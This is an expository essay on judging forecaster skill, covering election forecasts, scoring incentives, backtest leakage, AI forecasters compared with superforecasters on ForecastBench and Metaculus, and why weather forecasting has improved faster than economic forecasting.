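In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) asked how long it would take to tell real forecasters apart. They first compared a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin with a hypothetical forecaster who is right 75% of the time, because FiveThirtyEight had picked three of the last four winners. That forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of having picked more winners than the pundit. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would need six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 559.

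A simulation compared forecasters with each other by treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and generating 1,000 elections from it, including the correlations between states. An ideal forecaster who knew this model competed against four others, each of whom repeated the same forecasts in every election. The table gives the number of elections needed for 95% of the simulated score differences to fall on one side of zero.

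| Competing forecast | Brier score across states | States called correctly | Error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 27 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | more than 1,000 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 44 |

Even the shortest wait is 56 years, and requiring 80% power would roughly double the waits. The simulation also leaves out the way real elections change over time. It can't show which real forecast is best, because it starts by assuming which one is.

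The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that nobody can rank reasonable forecasts by their accuracy, but thought the coin-toss comparison left out too much information. Forecasters predict the margin as well as the winner, so someone who correctly forecasts a landslide has done more than guess a coin toss. He also thought the data could rule out some bad forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016.

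Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight pointed out that a coin-tosser would not know that Wyoming votes Republican and Connecticut votes Democratic. He suggested using how each state voted last time as a tougher baseline, and asked for a comparison based on vote shares. The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed giving each model an imaginary budget to bet against market prices, and expected the coin-tosser to lose heavily.

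Grimmer and his co-authors answered that even a forecaster who was right 85% of the time would take 48 years to distinguish from the coin-tosser, and longer to distinguish from a pundit who recognised the obvious elections. They accepted that the models teach something about politics, but did not accept that this justifies the probabilities. Gelman and Morris are right that margins can show much sooner that a forecast contains information, but a good record on margins doesn't establish whether a 60% chance should have been 70%.

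### Choosing the easy questions

Even a large number of independent questions won't give a fair comparison if forecasters choose which ones to answer. Someone who knows that an event has a probability of q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q). If her average so far is 0.16, she should skip all questions with a probability between 20% and 80%, because she expects them to worsen it. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* and add that any forecast between 40% and 60% would worsen her average whatever the outcome.

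Researchers usually respond as the Good Judgment Project did, by scoring people relative to others on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses the same method, while *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the crowd's median forecast.

Relative scores give forecasters new reasons to be selective about which questions they answer. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster is certain the event won't happen, she can gain a lead of only 0.0025, which lowers her average if she usually does better than that. Adding up the leads instead of averaging them removes this problem but rewards copying. The crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average, so someone who knows nothing about a question can gain by repeating it. One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a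 newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median. Relative scores also give people a reason to keep useful information from their rivals.

### Adjusting for difficulty

When forecasters answer different questions, differences in their raw average scores may mostly reflect differences between the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports that in a test of seven language models, the question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%. Seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, but the question's share is clearly much larger.

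The standard way to compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions is to estimate each question's difficulty from people who answered several sets. Suppose Ann scores 0.10 on one set and Ben scores 0.20 on another, where lower is better. Cleo answers both sets and scores 0.12 on Ann's and 0.24 on Ben's. Ben's set looks harder by 0.12, so his 0.20 is equivalent to 0.08 on Ann's set, and he ranks above her. With many forecasters and questions, a two-way fixed effects model does the same by fitting one number for each forecaster and one for each question. *An IRT forecasting model* uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school tests, to estimate skill and difficulty together.

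All these methods assume that the people who link the sets are equally good at both. If Cleo knew more about the subjects in Ann's set, Ben would get credit for difficulty that wasn't there. The assumption matters most when the links are indirect. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge that when ForecastBench, their contest between AI systems and people, compares forecasters who have no questions in common, the comparison depends entirely on the AI models that link them. Good Judgment makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

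For questions taken from prediction platforms, ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score to measure difficulty. This is fair only if a question that adds 0.10 to the market's error also adds 0.10 to every other forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that such a question added only about 0.07 to the average forecaster's error. Forecasters can therefore improve their adjusted scores by answering more questions on which the market's error is large. Adjusting for difficulty still seems better than using raw scores. In ForecastBench's own simulation, reported by Dominus, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

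### Early and late forecasts

The Good Judgment Project's scores showed that forecasting also gets easier as the deadline approaches, so anyone who joins late can look skilled. Organisers therefore average the scores over every day a question is open. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a contest that filled in the days before a person's first forecast with the median score of the others. This stops latecomers from gaining an advantage, but part of their score then comes from other people's forecasts.

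Averaging daily scores can also reward dishonesty if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question lasts two days and the event has a 20% chance of happening on each day that it hasn't happened yet. The total chance is 36%, so that is the honest forecast on the first day. If the event happens that day, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score, but otherwise it makes up only half. The forecaster therefore gets her best expected score by saying 47% on the first day. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule used on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, could also reward people for overstating a probability. Organisers can avoid this by counting all the planned days, including those after the event, but this gives a lot of weight to days when there was nothing left to forecast.

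### Many entrants and one prize

Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people enter a contest, and luck shifts each person's average score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The winner will typically beat the average by about 0.03. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence when they test more people. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the number of questions needed rises from 784 to about 2,400, so the correction also misses many people who are slightly better. The Good Judgment Project chose people in one year and tested them in the next, which avoids this loss but takes another year.

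Contestants may also try to increase the role of luck. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, imagine two forecasters who give an event chances of 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

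Gambling works even better when one event affects many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who thinks the next presidential election is a toss-up. If she answers every question about 2025 as if one candidate were certain to win, she has a 50% chance of an excellent score. An honest forecaster who allows for both outcomes will probably finish behind someone who guessed right.

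Paying everyone in proportion to a proper score would remove the incentive to misreport, but organisers like the publicity of one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing a single winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two entrants and one question, each one's chance is 50% plus half her lead in Brier score. The forecaster who believes 80% then does best by saying 80%, but by her own reckoning she has only a 50.5% chance of winning, so the prize is almost random. A version with a separate lottery for each question almost always finds the best forecaster if there are enough questions, but people are sure to gain from honesty only if they regard the questions as independent.

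### Tests on past events

Researchers who don't want to wait years for answers often run a backtest, in which a method forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Later information is hard to keep out. Financial researchers knew about this problem long before language models existed. Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest might use numbers that no investor had at the time.

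The choice of questions in a backtest can give away an answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who sees it in a 2025 backtest, which includes only settled questions, can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set of questions, they found that at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been settled by the test date, but this leaves fewer questions.

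Search engines leak answers too. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for material on 393 old questions, with the date filter set to exclude anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a 2016 article about North Korean missiles, with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such pages, a language model scored 0.24 when it saw only clean pages and 0.11 when it saw those with strong leaks. These were the worst cases, so the average distortion would be smaller. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a second model to remove leaks and also blocks the sites that settled the questions, but a filter can miss a subtle clue. A saved copy of the web from the right date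 is safer, but there may not be one.

A language model's training data may also include the outcome, and even a vague memory of it is enough to distort the model's score. Suppose the model would forecast 60% without that memory, but the memory moves its forecast halfway towards the outcome of "yes", to 80%. Its Brier score then falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters.

As with the rainfall series, comparing a model's scores from before and after its training data ends can't show how much of its accuracy came from memorised outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five models only on events after their training data ended. Four still did better on the earlier of these events, probably because their training data included more about the period just before them. A sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak, but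 it measures the leak only near that date. Researchers can also compare the model with one whose training data ended before all the events, provided that, without leaks, both models' accuracy would change in the same way over time.

Questions set before the event are a stronger test because no article, database or training file can contain an outcome that hasn't happened. Organisers should also choose the scoring rule and the treatment of missing answers in advance, so they can't later pick whichever version favours their method. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing over several separate periods. ForecastBench issues 500 questions every two weeks, so it passes 784 within a month, but a single war or market crash could decide many of them.

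## Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

Two organisations test AI systems against skilled people on questions set before the event, so the systems cannot have seen the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, runs ForecastBench. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, runs contests between professional forecasters and programs it calls bots. People led in both until 2025. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems had come so close that neither test could detect a difference, although critics say ForecastBench has never tested superforecasters at their best.

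### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that leads it through several steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system, made by the company FutureSearch. The system gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

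It reached this figure by splitting the question into four conditions that must all hold. Researchers would have to find treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, regulators would have to approve them in time, enough people would have to use them for a mild illness, and someone would have to be able to measure the decline. If each condition had a 50% chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%.

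The program also ran three copies of the model in parallel to search the web, and it cited 212 sources. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research and about 80 outside sources, reports that searching repeatedly, using the results of each search to choose the next, works better than searching once. In one live test, removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times as high.

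The model looks for base rates, among other things. In the case of colds, it found that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. Metaculus instructs its own simple bots to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. It also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. These instructions are close to what the Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers in an hour. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after a contest in autumn 2025, 40% of the 15 most successful said that their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the prizewinners. Better developers may do more of everything, so the survey can't show that base rates made the bots more successful.

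The program then collects several forecasts of the same event, preferably from different companies' models, because their errors are less alike. It can take the median or give all the reasoning to another model, which writes the final forecast. Cassi AI, whose system led ForecastBench in July 2026, uses the second method.

A last step corrects the system's habitual errors. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

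new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Developers estimate a and b from past questions. When a is 0, Platt scaling raises the odds to the power b, as in the adjustment for a crowd's average. A nonzero a corrects forecasts that are too high or too low overall. On yes-or-no Metaculus questions from two quarters, Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016. Many developers also forbid forecasts very close to 0% or 100%, because a bot sometimes treats an open question as settled and gives the wrong answer a probability near 100%.

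Comparing AI systems with people can be unfair if only the AI's forecasts are recalibrated. On 177 past Metaculus questions, one system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. The system's forecasts had been recalibrated with Platt scaling, but the crowd's had not. Without that step, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd.

These steps add a good deal to what the underlying model can do. In the autumn 2025 contest, the five best bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good program is worth about nine months of model progress. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the early 2025 contest, but by spring 2026 none of them reached the top ten.

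A rival system from the company Preseen put the probability for the question about colds at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it at 5% to 10%. As with Delphi, agreement doesn't show that any of them is right, and nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench avoids the long wait by asking many questions with near deadlines. Each round has 500 questions with yes-or-no answers. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated records. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a given 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of bird flu before 2026.

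The human sample is much smaller. According to Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, 39 superforecasters answered questions once, on 21 July 2024, and the median of their forecasts has been the benchmark since. By August 2026 the institute had scored this median on 521 dataset questions but only 57 market questions. Each type makes up half of the overall score, so a market question affects the superforecasters' score about nine times as much as a dataset question.

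*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark comparing AI systems with human forecasters. In its first results, superforecasters were clearly ahead of every AI system, and the public's median forecast ranked second. Bastani and colleagues reported that by October 2025 the public had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continues in a straight line, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

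In July 2026, a few months earlier than that central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named three developers whose systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters.

| Developer | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

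Each p-value is the chance of seeing a lead for the superforecasters at least as large as the actual one if the two were equally accurate. A chance of 41% gives no reason to think that the superforecasters are better than Cassi's system, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal, since small tests often miss real differences. The superforecasters' median still ranked first in the table the institute published with its announcement.

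The institute also reported that Cassi's system was the first AI system to pass the superforecasters on market questions. On an early ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters, but such early leads can disappear. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the same ranking, and Good Judgment found only one still ahead in April.

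The institute said its results fitted parity between AI systems and superforecasters better than an AI lead. It cautioned that the ranges of many entries overlapped with the superforecasters' range, that scores could change as more questions were settled, and that the comparison with a panel last questioned in 2024 becomes less reliable with time. A new superforecaster round was due in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

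### Were the superforecasters at their best?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the announcement within days. In *Not So Fast*, the company compared ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters had left two years earlier. AI developers can enter a better system every two weeks, while the human score still comes from a single day in 2024.

The institute listed the age of the sample among its caveats, and the autumn round is meant to fix this. People's unaided skill has probably changed little since 2024, but their tools have improved. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasts by 24% to 28%. Superforecasters using current models might therefore do better than the old panel, and the comparison would then be between AI alone and people working with AI.

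Good Judgment's second complaint was that the panel members worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support this, since teams beat individuals by a wide margin and frequent updaters tended to do better. However, the benchmark is the median of many people's forecasts, which removes part of each person's error. A reader of the institute's October report argued in a comment on Bastani and colleagues that comparing one model with a crowd's median favours the people. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

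The institute calls the superforecasters' median a human reference point that AI systems may exceed. It has never claimed that the median is the best people can do. The July result therefore compares AI systems with the combined forecasts of superforecasters working separately, and it doesn't show how the same systems would do against teams that discuss and revise their forecasts.

Good Judgment also thought the questions were too easy. It singled out two market questions, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can settle these from sports or climate databases, so the company called them dataset questions in disguise. The institute had said market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events, which would make them a better test of human-like skill.

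Good Judgment's examples don't quite prove its point, because a question that is easy to settle can still be hard to forecast. The market prices Dominus examined are better evidence. About half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered their outcomes nearly certain. The institute planned to revise the dataset questions in autumn 2026 and add questions about quantities, but it had announced no comparable change to the market questions.

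### Copied prices

For market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants in its main contest a recent price or crowd forecast from the question's source site. A model can do well by repeating that number. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the price it was given on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994.

Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention this. But the institute had published the figures nine months earlier, when Bastani and colleagues wrote that copying shows little about a model's abilities. They pointed to a separate ranking of models that see no prices and have no tools. They added that copying is not the best strategy, since the price is about ten days old when forecasts are due and a system with web access could look up the current one.

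Dominus measured how much knowing the market price improves forecasts, using 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. The institute runs its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The table gives approximate difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, converted from ForecastBench's published index.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
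| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| The institute's models without the price | 0.235 |
| The same models with the price | 0.102 |
| The price shown to entrants | 0.085 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 0.055 |

The simple models did barely better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the price. When they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it exactly, so their own reasoning made the forecasts less accurate.

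Dominus's best-known result is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after he corrected for running 527 tests. He describes this as the price entrants were shown, but his test uses the price on the due date, which is newer and more accurate, so nobody could have matched it by copying the price in the question. Against the price actually shown, 204 of the 273 entries on the published ranking did no better, a count that makes no allowance for luck. Most AI forecasters therefore did no better than the market price on either measure, but 442 overstates how many have been shown to do worse than the price they were given.

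The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants in the main contest may use any tools they like, so they can look up the latest price. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed every effect he describes.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to a convincing lead over the market. Copying the market can't explain a score better than the market price's, so both seem to have added something. Tested on their own, they had p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus defends testing them without a correction for the other 525 entries, because other people had named both before he began. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before anyone knew their scores, but much less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it scored so well, largely on the same questions.

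The *Financial Times* tried a different comparison, on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper's AI system did as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut, so the superforecasters' forecast was the most accurate. But there are only about eight such meetings a year, so a few good forecasts could be luck.

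### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

The Metaculus contests avoid several of these problems. Each season, professionals and bots answer a shared set of new questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that it would not pick bots that had just been lucky on the 99. It then combined each group's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

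The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of zero means a tie. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 50% and the bots gave it 41%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 49.4%, they score about −1.2.

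| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

For a year the bots showed no progress against the professionals, and then most of the gap disappeared between two contests. The ranges for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart, so luck on individual questions probably doesn't explain the change. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus's earlier finding that the professionals won every contest by a large margin. That finding was out of date by 2 September, when Metaculus published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

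The summer result appeared on 1 December. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The last range in the table, calculated from that p-value, is wider than the range for spring. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise, and the professionals could still lead by several points. Luck could easily produce the change from spring to summer (p = 0.784).

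In the spring contest, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, even though the average scores were almost level. If each team were equally likely to win each question, independently of the others, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The averages were close because the professionals were slightly better on a typical question but much worse on a few. The bots did relatively well on questions about quantities and worst on multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus had too few of either type to be sure.

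The professionals also led the bots more clearly as individuals than as a group. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Since the combined forecasts were almost equal, combining must have helped the bots more than the professionals. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and groups of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger groups did worse because they included too many weak bots. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer.

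Metaculus combined separate forecasts, so neither side was a team in the Good Judgment Project's sense. The contests therefore answer Good Judgment's complaint about an old human sample, but not its complaint about discussion.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, including bots. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

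de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows the standings on 20 August, with the summer Cup still in progress.

| Place | Entrant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind after the 2026 results, though by then he was working with Preseen. He thinks AI forecasters' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. He also reports that AI forecasters fail to open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes overconfident in their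 reasoning.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests between professionals and bots. More than a thousand people entered in spring, and with fifty questions, a high place depends a lot on luck. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, as were two of the bots.

Some developers cite their profits instead. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his system had taken most of the easy profits and others were competing for the rest. An AI system can check hundreds of small markets a week, which no person has time for, so it could make such profits without forecasting any single event better than an expert would.

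### A predicted limit

Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their prediction applies particularly to teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. They expect this because they think chance decides much of what happens in politics and trained people are already close to the best achievable accuracy. For example, if the best possible Brier score on a set of questions were 0.07 and a good team scored 0.08, no AI system could improve on the team by more than 0.01.

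They predict parity, so none of the results so far counts against them. To refute the prediction, an AI system would have to beat trained teams with access to simple tools, on geopolitical questions set in advance, and do so again in a second contest. A lead over the ForecastBench panel wouldn't be enough, because its members did not work as a team and many of the questions have nothing to do with geopolitics. Good Judgment has proposed a public contest with regular updates, several question formats and a range of deadlines, which would come closer to meeting these conditions than any held so far.

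Both sides would also need to agree beforehand on what "meaningfully" means. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring Metaculus contest, about 100 questions would usually be enough to detect a five-point lead. An AI would have a lead of about that size if it gave 53% to the outcomes that occurred and the human forecasters gave them 50%. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly call that too small to matter. A 20-point lead, the size of the professionals' lead over the bots in 2025, would be much harder to dismiss.

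Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that within a year or two, AI systems will either level off near the human level or go far beyond it. If they clearly and repeatedly beat human forecasters, that would show Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong. If they level off, the cause will be harder to establish. It may be impossible to predict politics more accurately, but systems that rely on market prices could also level off near the market's accuracy even if better forecasts were possible.

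## Why has weather forecasting improved faster than economic forecasting?

Kapoor and Narayanan's predicted limit is hard to check because nobody has measured how predictable politics is. Meteorologists have estimated how far ahead they could forecast the weather, and since about 1980 they have moved towards that limit by roughly a day per decade. Like meteorologists, economists use theories and large models, but they fail to foresee most recessions.

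### From equations to forecasts

At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by measuring the state of the atmosphere and using the laws of physics to calculate what it would do next. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, list these laws: the equations of fluid motion on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law that links pressure, density and temperature. Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how it changes in short time steps. By 2015 each step covered about half a billion grid points. For clouds and gusts smaller than the grid spacing, the computer uses formulas that represent their average effect.

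The calculation needs a starting state, but weather stations and satellites leave gaps. Forecasters fill them with the model's previous forecast and correct it with new observations. Suppose the last forecast put the temperature over a patch of ocean at 20 degrees, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a satellite measures 22 degrees, with a typical error of 0.5. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives:

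(20 × 1 + 22 × 4) / (1 + 4) = 21.6 degrees

Meteorologists call the corrected state the analysis. It is never exactly right, so they also run the model many times from slightly different starting states. If it rains in London in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 70%. They can then check how well calibrated these probabilities are.

Weather forecasters score their forecasts every day across the whole globe, which Bauer and colleagues see as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. Researchers can also trace a bad forecast to its source. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 put a weather pattern over Europe in the wrong place. Researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while keeping conditions in that area close to what had really happened, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

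### A day per decade

According to Bauer and colleagues, forecasts for three to ten days ahead improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

This figure is based on the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height, usually around five and a half kilometres, shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather. Forecasters subtract the normal height for the place and season from both the forecast and the actual height, so that forecasts don't score well just for predicting that January is colder than July. They then calculate the correlation between the two sets of departures, and regard a forecast above 60% as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate. But the correlation ignores the size of the departures, so a forecast whose departures were all half the correct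 size would still score 100%. It also doesn't directly measure whether rain forecasts have improved.

Hurricane forecasts have improved on a more practical measure, the error in a storm's predicted position. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) calculate in the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* that the centre's errors for Atlantic storms one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. In 2025 its two-day forecasts had 72% less error than a baseline that uses only the typical movements of past storms and the current storm's own motion.

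### Lorenz's limit

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from the middle of an earlier run. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, but the computer had stored 0.506127. The two runs matched at first, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month all resemblance disappeared. After twelve doublings, or about 48 days, an error of 0.000127 grows to 0.52, about as large as the original number.

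If errors always doubled at that rate, forecasters could look as far ahead as they liked by measuring more precisely. Each halving of the starting error would gain another four days. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere doesn't allow this. Errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. Observing ever smaller features therefore gains less and less time. In one idealised version of the argument, each halving of the smallest observed feature gains only 0.63 times as much time as the halving before. If the first gained five days, an endless series of improvements would gain:

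5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

The five days are only an illustration, but more detailed estimates also put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The limit varies with scale. Bauer and colleagues give hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for global ones.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs one of the leading global weather models. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that, outside the tropics, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for the second week keep improving, while the trend for the third and fourth weeks is only marginally significant.

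### Models that learn from past weather

Until a few years ago, all the leading global forecasts came from solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere. AI weather models use a neural network instead. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that most of them learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. The network predicts the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones, then uses that prediction as input for the following step.

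*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest system, which forecasts in six-hour steps up to 15 days ahead and adds random noise to produce 64 forecasts. Its developers trained it to minimise the continuous ranked probability score, which makes the same kind of comparison that forecasters use to grade the system.

ECMWF now runs an AI model alongside its physics-based one. Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI model's errors are 5% to 15% smaller on most measures. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, which is equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to underestimate their strength. It also uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026).

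Kocsis and Baran found that ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of wind speed at weather stations were substantially better than its AI forecasts, though statistical corrections removed much of the difference. ECMWF's technical advisers, by contrast, judged the AI model better at forecasting wind speed, especially over Europe. Which model is more accurate can therefore depend on where researchers test them and whether they correct the output first.

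The gains are clearest for hurricane tracks. On average, Google DeepMind's model forecasts cyclones three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates this extra day with roughly a decade of progress. That matches the old rate of one day per decade, although the old rate was based on a different measure.

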